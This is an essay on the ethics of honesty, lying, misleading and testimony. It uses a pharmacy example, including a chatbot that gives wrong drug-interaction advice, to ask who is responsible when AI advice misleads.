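# Honesty, testimony and machines: the moral weight of telling the truth, and who answers when an AI system misleads

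## What do honesty, testimony and responsibility mean?

Honesty is the practice of saying only what one believes and not trying to deceive. Philosophers use "testimony" to mean people telling each other things, whether in a courtroom or a shop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* begins with the point that much of what anyone knows about history, science or politics comes from what others say. People who abuse or neglect that dependence can expect to be blamed, and sometimes sued. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, now give advice in the same language people use, and it is disputed how far these terms apply to them.

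In an invented case, a woman who takes a blood thinner every day has a sore back and wants to know whether she can add a common painkiller. She shouldn't, because together the two can cause dangerous bleeding, but the answer she gets is yes. In one version, a pharmacist tells her this at the counter. In another, she reads it in the leaflet that came with the painkiller. In the third, she asks the chatbot on the pharmacy's website, which replies that the two are safe together. The pharmacy runs the chatbot, but the model inside it comes from another company. In every version, she believes the answer, takes both medicines and ends up in hospital.

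### Lies, misleading truths and mistakes

The pharmacist is the easiest case to start with because nobody doubts that he can lie. If he knows that the medicines clash but tells a customer they are safe together because he wants the sale, he meets the traditional definition of lying given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). That definition requires a person to make a statement, believe it is false, address it to someone else, and intend that person to believe it. It doesn't require the lie to succeed, so he has lied even if the customer doesn't believe him.

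Now suppose he says, "Plenty of my customers take both." This is true, but he hopes she will conclude something false from it. Viebahn, Wiegmann and colleagues (2021) discuss a similar example in *Can a Question Be a Lie?* A woman on her deathbed wants to know how her son is. Her doctor met him the day before and found him in good health, but has since learned that an accident killed him. It would be a lie to say "Your son is fine", but "I saw your son yesterday and he was fine" is true and misleading. Misleading someone means causing a false belief without asserting anything you believe is false. Most theorists of lying distinguish it from lying, though they disagree about whether it is any better.

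Ordinary speakers distinguish lying from misleading slightly differently than most philosophers do. If a pharmacist asks, "Did you know that these two medicines are safe together?", he has not strictly stated anything, and the philosopher Andreas Stokke concludes that such a question can mislead but cannot be a lie. In a series of experiments by Viebahn and colleagues, however, native English speakers judged questions of this kind to be lies, even when they could choose "misleading" or "deceiving" instead. They still classed clear cases of misleading separately. So a complaint that someone "lied" may cover more than most philosophers' definitions allow.

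Suppose next that the pharmacist misremembers and sincerely thinks the combination is safe. He has made an honest mistake, but in the broad sense of the word he has still misled the customer, because he leaves her with a false belief without asserting anything he thinks is false. This innocent kind of misleading matters because it needs no bad intention and perhaps no intention at all.

The awkward case is the pharmacist who has a long queue, has not checked, has no idea whether the medicines clash and doesn't much care. "Yes, you're fine," he says. He does not believe that this is false, so on the traditional definition he is not lying. Some philosophers think the definition is wrong here. Seana Shiffrin counts it as lying to assert something without qualification when one has no view either way, and Thomas Carson thinks it enough that the speaker does not believe what he says. Whoever is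 right about the word "lie", the man is not honest, because he has said something he does not believe. (Some philosophers describe chatbots in just these terms, which needs an argument of its own.)

Philosophers have also long disagreed about whether lying requires an intention to deceive. A frightened witness at the trial of a violent criminal may give false evidence while hoping that nobody believes it. Many philosophers say he is still lying, so they drop the intention from the definition. Others keep it, and some of them argue that the witness does intend to deceive, because he intends to conceal what he knows. If the intention is dropped, more statements count as lies, but the definition still includes a requirement about what the speaker believes, which is harder to apply to a machine.

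The leaflet cannot lie because it has no beliefs, but the manufacturer can lie through it. On the traditional definition, a person can lie to a general audience by publishing an untruthful report or advertisement, and can lie through something that is not a person, such as by keying false answers into a bank's cash machine. If people at the manufacturer knew of the bleeding risk and had "safe together" printed anyway, they lied to every customer who read the leaflet.

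### Honesty and accuracy

The sincere pharmacist who gets it wrong is honest but inaccurate. Someone can also lie while saying something true. Suppose another customer asks whether a different pair of medicines is safe to take together. The pharmacist believes it isn't, but he wants the sale, so he tells her it is. He has mixed the medicines up with something else, and they are in fact safe together. He has still lied to her, even though what she now believes is true and she comes to no harm.

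In Jean-Paul Sartre's short story *The Wall*, Pablo Ibbieta, a prisoner in the Spanish Civil War, believes that his comrade is hiding with cousins but tells his interrogators that the man is in the cemetery. The comrade turns out to be there, and they arrest him. On the traditional definition, Ibbieta lied, although what he said was true.

Accuracy is the match between what someone says and the facts, whatever the speaker believes, while honesty depends on how the words relate to what is in the speaker's mind. Anyone with a good drug reference can check the accuracy of the leaflet or the chatbot, but testing the chatbot for honesty would require knowing what, if anything, it believes. A run of accurate sentences doesn't establish honesty either, as the remark "plenty of my customers take both" shows.

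### Assertion and testimony

On most accounts, lying is a kind of assertion, and to assert something is roughly to claim that it is the case. Defining assertion as presenting something as true would be too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* gives the example of an obsolete label on a bottle, which in some sense still presents its content as true although no one is asserting it any more. A guess also presents its content as true without being an assertion.

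One influential family of views explains assertion by the responsibility the speaker takes on. Charles Sanders Peirce held that someone who asserts something becomes liable to social or at least moral penalties if it is false, unless he has a good excuse. For William Alston, the speaker knowingly lays himself open to blame if the claim is false. Robert Brandom emphasizes the conversation that follows, in which the speaker has to defend the claim against legitimate challenges and the hearer may repeat it and build on it. John MacFarlane adds that the speaker may refer a challenge to whoever told him, but must otherwise either defend the claim or withdraw it. So if the customer asks, "How do you know?", the pharmacist must give his grounds, refer her to the manufacturer, or retract the claim. On this understanding, an assertion presents something as true in a way that opens the speaker to criticism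 if it is false or unfounded.

The phrase "false or unfounded" hides a disagreement about what a speaker needs in order to assert something. Timothy Williamson holds that one must assert only what one knows, so the sincere but mistaken pharmacist has broken the rule however carefully he checked. Others require only good justification. Experimenters have tried to settle the matter by asking ordinary speakers. John Turri described a woman who wrongly thinks she owns a 1990 Rolex because her inventory lists one, and asked participants whether she should tell a guest that she has it. Most said no, which favours the stricter rule. Kevin Reuter and Peter Brössel pointed out that the woman knows her inventory is sometimes wrong, and that "should" differs from "may". When they changed both details, most participants' answers favoured the justification rule. Later work by Neri Marsili and Alex Wiegmann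 suggests that Turri's participants took "should" to mean what would serve the woman's aims. The recent evidence therefore favours judging speakers by their grounds, though it is hardly conclusive.

A speaker may need better grounds for a claim when the stakes are higher. A cook who vaguely remembers making a curry without cheese has good enough grounds to say so to a guest who dislikes cheese, but needs much better grounds if the guest has a deadly allergy to it. A pharmacist advising someone who takes a blood thinner also needs strong grounds, because a mistake could be fatal.

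Testimony is telling someone something so that they may believe it on the speaker's word. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, it happens whenever one person tells another something, and court testimony is only a special case. Telling, arguably unlike asserting, requires a hearer. If Bill announces that the station is closed after Lisa has left the room, he has asserted it but failed to tell her.

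Philosophers disagree about what else testimony requires. For Peter Graham, a statement is testimony if the speaker offers it as evidence that what it says is true. C. A. J. Coady also requires that the speaker be competent in the matter and that the statement be addressed to someone who needs evidence. If a stranger in the queue says that the combination is fine, Graham would count that as testimony, but Coady probably would not. Philosophers also disagree about why a person's word is a reason to believe what they say. On the assurance view, the speaker gives the hearer a reason by taking responsibility for the truth of the statement, while on the evidential view the speaker's word is evidence, like an instrument reading.

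### Causing, blaming, answering and paying

"Responsible" is an even more ambiguous word than "lie". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this with a story about a sea captain, which Johnson retells in *Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard, since that was his job. He got drunk every night and was responsible for losing the ship. There were rumours that he was insane, but doctors found him responsible for his actions. He maintained that winter storms were responsible for the loss. The courts held him criminally responsible for negligence and legally responsible for the loss of life and property. In this story, the word variously refers to a role, a cause, a mental capacity and a liability.

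Causing a harm is the least demanding of these notions, since even a storm can do it. A driver who has a heart attack and runs a stop sign causes the crash that follows but may deserve no blame. In the pharmacy case, the leaflet causes the bleeding just as the pharmacist does.

A person is morally responsible for an action if it is fitting to praise or blame them for it. Johnson gives three conditions for blame: the person could understand and control the behaviour, did something they were not supposed to do, and thereby caused the harm. The lying pharmacist clearly meets all three. Whether the sincere pharmacist is to blame depends mostly on the second. Checking is part of a pharmacist's job, so he probably failed in his duty if he answered from memory. The stranger in the queue had no such duty, which partly excuses giving the same wrong answer.

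Being answerable means being open to a demand to justify, correct or withdraw what one did or said. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, thinks philosophers have been so preoccupied with blame that they have missed how basic this is. He takes the most basic kind of responsibility to be the ability to explain oneself as a rational being, either with a justification (there was good reason to do it) or with an excuse (there was not, but there was good reason for being in the state that led to it). The explanation need not succeed, because someone who gives a bad justification can still answer for himself. But a man who is shoved into a bystander, with no chance to prevent it, has nothing to answer for. According to Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, Hart bases answerability on the capacity to understand the considerations that bear on one's action and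 the capacity to direct one's own behaviour.

A person can be answerable for a false statement without being to blame for it. In the pharmacy example, the customer can fairly ask any of the pharmacists, "Why did you tell me yes?" One of them may be able to reply that he looked the combination up in the standard reference and that the reference was wrong. He has then answered for what he said, and the customer may well decide not to blame him. The leaflet can't answer the question at all. The chatbot will produce a paragraph of reasons in the form of a justification, but whether it is one is disputed.

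Liability is a legal duty to compensate. It often follows blame but doesn't have to. Under strict liability, a company may have to pay for harm caused by a defective product even though it took every possible care. A person can also be to blame without being liable. The pharmacist who lied and happened to be right did something wrong, but his customer has no injury to claim for.

### How a chatbot arrives at its answer

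The core of the chatbot is a language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. The company that makes it trains the function on an enormous body of text. At each point in the text, the function assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the token that came next more probable. To generate an answer, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the function again on the longer text. After the customer's question, "Yes" might get a probability of, say, 0.7 and "No" 0.2. These figures reflect whatever the training has captured about the two drugs, but also how people usually answer similar questions. They are probabilities of words, so a high figure for "Yes" is not in itself an estimate that the medicines are safe.

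A model with only this training continues text, and may well continue a question with more questions. So the company trains it further. People or other models compare or grade possible answers, and the company adjusts the model's numbers to make the preferred kind more probable. Graders tend to prefer accurate answers, but they may also prefer a clear, friendly answer whose error they missed. The pharmacy then adds instructions, such as to keep answers short, be polite and stick to its own products. The software places these before the customer's question, and she normally never sees them. The pharmacy may also connect the model to a database of drug interactions. The "yes" on her screen depends on all of this and on how she worded her question, including whether she mentioned the blood thinner.

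Three parties contributed to that answer. The developer designed and trained the model. The operator, here the pharmacy, made it available to others; legal texts often use "deployer" for this role. The user, here the customer, asked the question and acted on the reply.

Her case raises three questions. Do honesty and testimony matter morally in their own right, or only because honest speakers tend to leave people with true beliefs? Can whatever matters about them apply to a machine's output? And how are blame and legal liability for harmful advice divided among the developer, the operator, the user and perhaps the system itself?

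Answering "no" to an early question doesn't settle the later ones. If honesty had no value beyond its effects, a chatbot might or might not be capable of honesty, and the customer would still be bleeding. If a chatbot cannot assert anything, the pharmacy may still have asserted something through it, much as a manufacturer does through a leaflet, and someone may have been careless in putting it on the website. Even if everyone took proper care and nobody deserves blame, there is still a hospital bill, and the law has to either leave it with the customer or make someone else pay.

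## Is honesty a duty in its own right?

Most people agree that lying is usually wrong, but philosophers disagree about why, and especially about whether anything is wrong with a lie that does no harm. Suppose a widow asks the pharmacist whether her husband would have lived if she had collected his heart medicine a day earlier. The pharmacist thinks he probably would have, but says, "No, it would have made no difference." She goes home comforted and never learns otherwise. If lies are wrong only because of their effects, this one is hard to fault. But if honesty is a duty in its own right, the pharmacist had a reason not to lie, even if kindness gave him a better reason to do so.

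Two other cases test theories of honesty. Most people think it is right to tell a lie that saves a life, which is awkward for the view that lying is always wrong. A misleading truth, such as "Plenty of my customers take both", can deceive as effectively as a lie, and this makes it harder to argue that there is something special about lying.

### Kant and the murderer

Immanuel Kant gave the strictest answer. He held that it is a crime to lie even to a murderer who asks whether the friend he is chasing has taken refuge in your house. The French writer Benjamin Constant had attributed this view to "a German philosopher" and cited it as proof that an unconditional duty to tell the truth would make society impossible. Kant took this to be about him and replied in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797). He accepted the view as his own and said he had already defended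 it in print, though Timmermann (2025), in the *Introduction* to a book on the essay, finds that he evidently hadn't.

Constant argued that one person's duty corresponds to another person's right, so people owe the truth only to those who have a right to it. He held that nobody has a right to a truth that injures others, so the murderer has no claim to an honest answer.

Kant agreed that lying to the murderer does him no wrong, since he is unjustly forcing the householder to speak. But he thought the lie wrongs humanity in general, because a liar undermines, as far as he can, people's belief in declarations, and all rights founded on contracts depend on that belief. Kant also thought a "right to the truth" made no sense, because truth is not a possession that one can grant to one person and refuse to another. He held that the duty to be truthful is the same towards everyone.

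If the householder says yes and the murderer kills his friend, Kant holds that the householder has not wronged the friend, because harming someone is different from wronging him. The householder was not free to say anything else, so the harm is an accident. A householder who lies, however, must answer for everything that follows. Suppose he says that his friend is out, and the friend has slipped away without his knowledge. The murderer leaves, meets the friend in the street and kills him. Kant says the liar may justly be accused of causing the death, because if he had told the truth as he knew it, neighbours might have caught the murderer searching the house.

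Augustine discussed the puzzle long before Kant. He told of a bishop named Firmus, who was hiding a man from the emperor's messengers and said that he could neither lie nor betray him. If the messengers ask whether the man is in a particular place, refusing to answer would give him away, so Augustine recommended saying, "I know where he is but I will never point it out." As Timmermann notes, Kant rules out such evasions by stipulating that the householder can't avoid saying yes or no. Kant's view is therefore narrower than people sometimes think. The householder has no duty to volunteer his friend's location, but he must tell the truth if he can't avoid answering.

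The argument about contracts is weak. One lie to a murderer does not make anyone's contracts less secure, and people could go on trusting contracts even if everybody knew that householders lie to murderers. Cambridge University Press' *Bidding farewell to Kant's murderer at the door* (2025) dismisses the argument as "woefully inadequate philosophically" and traces it to a pamphlet that J. D. Michaelis presented in 1750. Kant could reply that his argument does not depend on actual damage. He says the liar does wrong "formally", by treating truthfulness as a rule with exceptions, and that anyone who asks to consider exceptions before agreeing to be truthful is already a potential liar. But this assumes that the rule has no exceptions, which is what Constant disputed.

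Kant gives another argument in the ethical part of his *Metaphysics of Morals*, where he treats lying as a violation of a duty to oneself because any untruthful declaration degrades the person who makes it. He also says that someone who tries to prove the duty of truthfulness from the harm that lies do to others has proved a duty of benevolence instead. This is a very clear statement of the view that honesty is a duty in its own right. On this view, the pharmacist's lie to the widow is wrong however much it comforts her and however well he keeps the secret.

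### Korsgaard's two levels

Many of Kant's admirers have tried to keep his ethics without accepting his view that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer looking for his victim. Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, does so by comparing different versions of the categorical imperative, Kant's basic moral principle.

The Formula of Universal Law forbids acting on any policy that one could not also will everyone to follow. On Korsgaard's reading, a policy fails this test if it would stop working once everyone adopted it. Borrowing money on a false promise fails because nobody would believe such promises if everyone short of cash made them. But the formula permits a householder to lie to a murderer at the door, because that policy would still work if everyone followed it. The murderer presumably hides his purpose, so he thinks the householder does not know he is a murderer, and he would believe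 what he heard even if everybody always lied to murderers.

The Formula of Humanity is stricter. It requires treating people always as ends and never merely as means, which Korsgaard takes to rule out any action that the other person could not possibly assent to. If someone asks you for a loan and falsely promises to repay it, and you see through the promise but hand over the money anyway, you are giving him a handout rather than accepting his promise. A lie works only on someone who does not know it is a lie, so nobody can assent to it while it is working. The liar tries to use another person's reason as a tool to get the result he wants.

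That applies to the widow too. Korsgaard allows that a patient can tell her doctor, "Don't tell me if I am fatally ill, even if I ask," but says that agreeing to remain uninformed is not agreeing to be deceived. The widow asked, and she hasn't even agreed to remain uninformed.

Korsgaard concludes that morality has two levels. The Formula of Humanity, under which every lie is wrong, is an ideal for ordinary life. When living up to it would make someone a tool of evil, it becomes a goal to work towards, and only the Formula of Universal Law still binds without exception. The householder may then lie, and he has good reasons to, because he has a duty to help his friend and owes it to himself not to let a murderer use his honesty.

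Korsgaard's argument permits lying to the murderer, as most people want, but it does so because he is being deceptive. His plan to kill plays no direct part. She accepts an odd consequence of this. If a philanthropist pretends to be conducting a survey in order to find deserving people, and you know what he is doing, her argument cannot show that lying to him for the money is impermissible. She can say only that you have no good reason to do it. The argument from universal law also no longer applies if the murderer openly announces what he wants. In that case Korsgaard recommends refusing to answer, and allows a lie only if he extorts an answer by force. Alexander Pruss objects in *Kantian Maxims and Lying* that the Formula of Universal Law, too, commits Kant to the ban on lying. If he is right, Korsgaard's lower level does not permit the lie either.

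### Ross and the implicit promise

In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) held that both Kant and his opponents had made morality too simple. He thought people have several basic duties, including keeping promises, making up for wrongs, helping others and not injuring them. He called these prima facie duties, meaning that a person ought to fulfil each one unless another duty is more pressing in the circumstances. He grouped truthfulness with keeping promises, because someone who enters into conversation implicitly undertakes not to tell lies, much as the writer of a history book undertakes not to write fiction.

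Ross argues that promises matter for more than their results. He imagines a case where keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 for someone who was promised nothing. If only results mattered, you ought to break the promise. Ross thinks that hardly anyone would believe this, and that only a much greater difference would justify breaking it. By the same reasoning, a lie needs more than a slight advantage to justify it.

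The lie that saves a life easily meets that standard. The householder breaks an implicit promise to the murderer, but protecting his friend matters far more. The lie to the widow is a closer case. Her distress is a reason to lie and the implicit promise is a reason not to, and Ross offers no formula for weighing them. He says that judgements about what to do in a particular case are never certain, and that anyone who acts on them takes a moral risk. Even if the pharmacist is right to lie, the duty he overrides remains. Ross says that someone who rightly breaks a promise should feel compunction, though not shame, and should try to make it up to the other person.

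It isn't obvious that people make any such promise by speaking. A man who announces that he will lie whenever it suits him has surely not promised to be truthful, yet his lies don't seem any more innocent for that. Ross could say that they are wrong because they injure people, but a harmless lie from this man would then have nothing against it. The content of the promise matters as well. If speakers undertake only not to tell lies, then "Plenty of my customers take both" breaks no promise and is wrong only because it endangers the customer. If they undertake not to deceive, it breaks the same promise that a lie would. (What speakers owe to people who take their word needs a fuller treatment than Ross gives it.)

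### Mill, Sidgwick and the value of trust

John Stuart Mill thought that actions are right insofar as they promote happiness. People often accuse utilitarians like him of allowing any convenient lie. Mill answers this charge in "What Utilitarianism Is", the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1863), where he says that a convenient lie is usually not useful once we count all its effects. It weakens the liar's sensitivity about telling the truth and people's trust in each other's word, on which he thinks all present social well-being chiefly depends. He adds that "any, even unintentional, deviation from truth" has some of this effect.

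Mill allows exceptions, mainly where someone can save another person from great and undeserved evil only by denying a fact. His examples are keeping information from a criminal and keeping bad news from someone who is dangerously ill. He wants people to define the limits of these exceptions so that they spread no further than necessary. Henry Sidgwick, a later utilitarian, reaches a similar conclusion in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He finds that common sense allows some benevolent deceptions but has no clear rule for which ones. He thinks the only way to decide is to weigh the gain from each deception against the danger to mutual confidence.

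Here is how the weighing might go for the widow, with invented numbers. The lie spares her 10 units of distress. If she discovers it, she and her friends will stop trusting the pharmacist, which will cost 60 units. If the probability of discovery is $p$, the expected value of the lie is

$$10 - 60p.$$

At a 20% chance of discovery, the balance is 10 − 12 = −2, so the pharmacist should tell the truth. At 10%, it is 10 − 6 = +4, so he should lie. The verdict changes at one chance in six. He says the same words with the same intention in both cases, and only the odds of getting caught differ.

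If lying is also wrong in itself, and this counts for 3 units against it, the balance is −5 at a 20% chance of discovery and +1 at 10%. The lie is still the better choice at 10%, but by less, and the threshold for telling the truth falls to a chance of about 12%. If the wrong counts for 5 units, the pharmacist should tell the truth even at 10%. With no chance of discovery, the effects alone favour the lie by 10 units, but someone who thinks that lying is wrong in itself would still subtract something for that wrong. Ross would not want to treat a broken promise as a quantity of harm, so the 3 units are better understood as the strength of a reason. No number could represent Kant's view, because he held that no amount of comfort could outweigh the wrong.

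Even if the lie could never be discovered, Mill can reply that it would weaken the pharmacist's habit of truthfulness, and he will have other customers. This harm is real, but it depends on facts about the pharmacist. If he is retiring that afternoon, or if he can tell kind lies to widows without becoming readier to tell other lies, Mill has little or nothing left to object to.

In practice, the pharmacist also has to estimate the chance of discovery, and he has a motive to underestimate it. If he thinks it is 10% when it is really 20%, he will tell a lie that does more harm than good and feel kind for doing it. Mill recommends relying on general rules that people have learned from long experience, and working out the effects of an act only when those rules conflict. He compares people who follow such rules to sailors, who go to sea with their astronomical calculations already done.

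In *Lying: Moral Choice in Public and Private Life* (1978), Sissela Bok builds this worry about biased estimates into her theory. She starts from a presumption against lying, under which a lie needs a justification and a true statement ordinarily doesn't. Liars tend to overrate the good their lies will do and overlook the harm, because they look at the matter from their own side. Bok asks them to consider how the lie looks to the person they deceive. They should first look for a truthful alternative, and then ask whether they could defend the lie to a public of reasonable people. The pharmacist could say that nobody can know for certain, or that the widow looked after her husband with great care, and both may well be true. The householder facing a murderer has no such alternative, and reasonable people would probably accept his lie.

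Bok's test of publicity conflicts with Sidgwick's view that it can sometimes be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly. Sidgwick's view is hard to avoid if only effects matter, because a kind lie that nobody hears about damages trust less than a public policy of telling kind lies.

### Shiffrin and Williams

Most people sense that there is something wrong with the lie to the widow, and this does not seem to depend on the chance that she will find out. Seana Shiffrin tries to explain why in *Speech Matters* (2014). People can guess at what others think from their faces and behaviour, but for anything precise they depend on being told. They also need to know one another's minds to be moral agents at all, since otherwise they couldn't understand what others need, correct their own beliefs or work together. Sincere speech is therefore something like a shared channel.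 A liar uses it to present a statement as what he believes when it isn't, and if people generally did this, the channel would be useless.

Mill's argument also concerns trust, but Shiffrin's does not depend on showing that a particular lie makes anyone less trusting. Even if the widow never finds out, the pharmacist has given her a false view of his mind through the only means she has of knowing it. One might ask why that matters so much if communication still works as well as before. Shiffrin answers, much as Kant does, that the liar acts on a principle nobody could accept as a general rule for speech. Readers who are unpersuaded by this reasoning in Kant may not find it convincing here either.

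Shiffrin handles the case of the murderer better than Kant does. In some settings, such as a play, there is no presumption of truthfulness, because nobody has reason to take what a speaker says as his own belief. Shiffrin thinks the presumption can also lapse when someone has no right to expect cooperation. The murderer can't reasonably expect true information that would help him kill, so a false answer about the friend isn't a lie in her sense. But he keeps some claim to the truth, so if the householder offers him a way to surrender safely, that offer must be sincere. Enemies can't make peace if they can't believe each other about anything.

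Bernard Williams, in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), starts from the same place as Mill but reaches a different conclusion. He imagines a simple society whose members need to pool information because each sees things the others do not. To do this, they need two virtues. Sincerity is the disposition to say what one believes, and Accuracy is the disposition to take the trouble to get one's beliefs right. Accuracy in this sense is a trait of a person rather than a property of a statement. The sincere pharmacist who answered from memory fell short in Accuracy.

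Both virtues are useful, but Williams argues that they would not be useful enough if people valued them only for their usefulness. If someone tells the truth only when it benefits him, others will know this and stop relying on him. Trust works only if people care about truthfulness for its own sake. For Williams, something has intrinsic value if human beings need to value it for its own sake and can make sense of doing so. He can therefore explain why honesty matters by its benefits without telling the pharmacist to calculate them each time. A sceptic might say this shows only that it is useful to believe honesty matters in itself. Williams would reply that nothing more is needed if people can explain why they care about honesty and still accept that explanation on reflection.

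### Is misleading any better than lying?

On Mill's and Sidgwick's accounts, lying is no worse in itself than misleading. The misleading truth "Plenty of my customers take both" and the lie "They are safe together" are equally bad if they leave the customer with the same false belief and the same chance of injury. Korsgaard, a Kantian, comes close to the same conclusion, because she counts even tidying up an anecdote or emphasizing something to get a reaction as an attempt to manage someone else's reason. Kant's 1797 essay, however, concerns only declarations that the speaker believes to be false, so a misleading truth does not break the duty it describes.

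One argument for misleading rather than lying is that the hearer draws the conclusion herself. The pharmacist said only that many customers take both, and the customer could have asked what happened to them. Shiffrin's account offers another argument. The pharmacist believes what he said, so he has not corrupted the channel of communication as a liar would, though he may still wrong the customer by deceiving her.

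In *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), Jennifer Saul argues against a general moral difference between lying and misleading. In one of her examples, a man who wants to kill a woman cooks dinner for her, knowing that she is allergic to peanuts. She asks whether he has put any peanuts in the food, and he truthfully says no, because he has used peanut oil. It would be absurd to think that he has acted any better than if he had lied. Saul suggests that people confuse the act with the person. A speaker who takes care not to lie may show scruples, even when what he does is just as bad. She makes exceptions for settings such as a courtroom, where a lawyer's job is to ask follow-up questions and a witness may be entitled to leave gaps in an answer.

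The peanut oil case is convincing, but it involves a murder, which may be so bad that any difference between lying and misleading is too small to notice. The widow's case is a better test. If the pharmacist says, "The doctors did everything they could," hoping she will conclude that the delay didn't matter, many people would feel that he has treated her slightly better than if he had lied. She can still ask him more, but that helps her very little if she can't tell that there is more to ask. Williams was similarly suspicious of people who are careful to say only what is literally true but freely deceive others, and thought that they make a fetish of assertion.

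### Turning the theories into rules

Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, wrote some of these theories as logical rules and ran them on a computer. Their example simplifies Sartre's story about Pablo Ibbieta, who sends his interrogators to the cemetery without knowing that his comrade is there. In their version, Pablo first tells them that the comrade, Ramon, is in Madrid, which is false.

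The program keeps one list of what Pablo believes and another of what is actually the case. A statement is honest if its content follows from the first list and true if it follows from the second. Causal rules then work out what happens. If the interrogators search the place where Ramon is hiding, for example, they kill him. A killing counts as −4 and a lesser harm as −3. The program compares whole courses of action, including keeping silent and trying to escape, and gives these verdicts on the two lies:

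| Rule | "Madrid" | "The cemetery" |
|---|---|---|
| Never be dishonest | Wrong | Wrong |
| Be honest unless the hearer does not deserve the truth | Permissible | Permissible |
| Be honest unless the truth would have worse consequences | Permissible | Permissible |
| Do what you expect to turn out best | Permissible, if he then escapes | Wrong |
| Do what will in fact turn out best | Permissible | Wrong |

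The cemetery lie fails the fourth rule because Pablo expects the interrogators to find nobody there and come back to punish him, whereas a trip to Madrid would give him a chance to escape. When Icard and colleagues leave out the possibility of escape and judge each statement on its own, both lies pass the fourth rule. The cemetery lie fails the last rule because of a coincidence Pablo could not have known about.

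They also change the story so that Pablo is talking to a good friend who secretly has a motive to kill Ramon. The rule about who deserves the truth now forbids the lie, because the friend is not a murderer by nature, while the rule about worse consequences still permits it. They think this case separates Constant's view from one based on consequences. But Constant, as Kant quotes him, said that nobody has a right to a truth that injures others. Telling the friend the truth would still injure Ramon, so Constant would probably have allowed this lie as well.

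The program's treatment of Kant has a similar problem. When the researchers judge each statement on its own, they add a rule against enabling a killing to the rule against dishonesty. Together the two rules forbid every answer Pablo could give, true or false. Kant would not have accepted that Pablo was trapped, because he held that a person who tells the truth under compulsion does not do the harm that follows. In both cases the program shows how much depends on the exact wording of a principle, which is a good reason to write principles out like this.

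The program covers less of the present question than its title suggests. Icard and colleagues treat any badness in the lie itself as negligible beside a death, which is reasonable in Pablo's case but leaves out what is in dispute in the widow's. Their "expected" consequences are those that follow if Pablo's beliefs are true. They involve no probabilities, so they could not reproduce the change between a 10% and a 20% chance of discovery. The model also doesn't represent an intention to deceive, so "Plenty of my customers take both" would count as honest because the pharmacist believes it. Nor can it represent a speaker who neither believes nor disbelieves what he says, like the pharmacist who answered without checking or caring.

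### The speaker's will, the hearer's claim and the effects

These philosophers give different accounts of what makes lying wrong. For Kant, the wrong lies mainly in the speaker's will, in his readiness to declare what he does not believe. Shiffrin also looks to what the speaker does with his own beliefs, and Williams to the kind of person he is. For Ross, lying violates a claim that the speaker gave the hearer by entering into conversation. Korsgaard's Formula of Humanity involves both speaker and hearer, since the liar tries to control a decision that belongs to the hearer. Bok asks what the hearer could accept, but also counts the damage to trust. For Mill and Sidgwick, only the effects ultimately matter.

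Suppose a printing fault drops the word "not" from a leaflet that should say "not safe together". Nobody intended the false statement, so there is no readiness to lie for Kant to condemn, and nobody has tried to manipulate the customer's reasoning. The effects can still be as bad as those of a lie. The customer may bleed, and other people may stop trusting leaflets, which is the kind of damage Mill attributed even to unintentional untruths.

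The customer may well have a claim that the leaflet be right. On Ross's account, such claims arise when someone intentionally leads her to expect something. The manufacturer did this by printing advice and inviting her to rely on it, so her claim is against the manufacturer. It is disputed whether a chatbot has a will. If it has none, like the leaflet, its false answers can still do harm and damage trust, but any claim to the truth that the customer has must be against the people who put the chatbot in front of her.

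## What does a speaker owe someone who takes their word?

A customer can believe what a pharmacist tells her without believing him. Suppose he says that two medicines are safe together. She suspects that he is lying to get the sale, so she infers that he thinks they are unsafe together. But she also thinks he is so ignorant that he is always wrong about medicines, so she concludes that they are safe together. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a case like this in "What Is It to Believe Someone?" (1979). The customer believes the statement but hasn't taken the pharmacist's word for it, so if she comes to harm she can hardly complain that he let her down.

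Peter Graham, reviewing a book by the philosopher Richard Moran in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives a simpler example. A man with a strong Scottish accent tells you that he is Scottish, and you believe it because of the accent. You would have learned the same thing from hearing him read out a bus timetable.

Believing a person means relying on him for the truth of what he says. W. D. Ross thought that people owe each other truthfulness because they implicitly promise it by entering into conversation. Defenders of the assurance view focus instead on the act of telling someone a particular thing. They think this act explains both why the hearer is entitled to believe what she is told and what complaint she has if it is false.

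### Giving one's word

Angus Ross, a different philosopher, argued in 1986 that a person's word is not evidence. Smoke is evidence of fire because nobody decides what it will indicate. But the pharmacist chooses whether to say "safe" or "not safe", so he can't regard his own choice of words as a sign that they are true, or honestly present them to the customer as one. Angus Ross thought the pharmacist instead offers a guarantee by taking responsibility for the truth of what he says, and the customer accepts the guarantee by believing him.

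Moran (2005) developed this idea in *Getting Told and Being Believed*. If you find a cigarette butt in an ashtray and then learn that someone left it there to make you believe something, you will normally trust it less. People also choose their words to influence what others believe, so Moran thinks that if words were only evidence, hearers should be just as suspicious of them.

A pharmacist gives a customer an assurance when he freely tells her, "Yes, you can take both," and intends her to see that he is taking responsibility for the truth of what he says. This gives her a right to complain if it is false or if he can't support it. Because she recognises that he has openly taken on this responsibility, she has a reason to believe him. Seeing him take the same two medicines himself might also persuade her, but it wouldn't give her this reason.

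Hinchman's *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (2005) describes the same exchange as an invitation. In his definition, a speaker sincerely tells a hearer something if he asserts it intending that her recognition of this intention will give her access to an entitlement to believe it, and she does recognise it. She needs to understand what he is doing, but she needs no separate evidence that he is reliable. The entitlement is prima facie, so other information can override it. The speaker only makes the entitlement available, and she acquires it by accepting his invitation to trust him.

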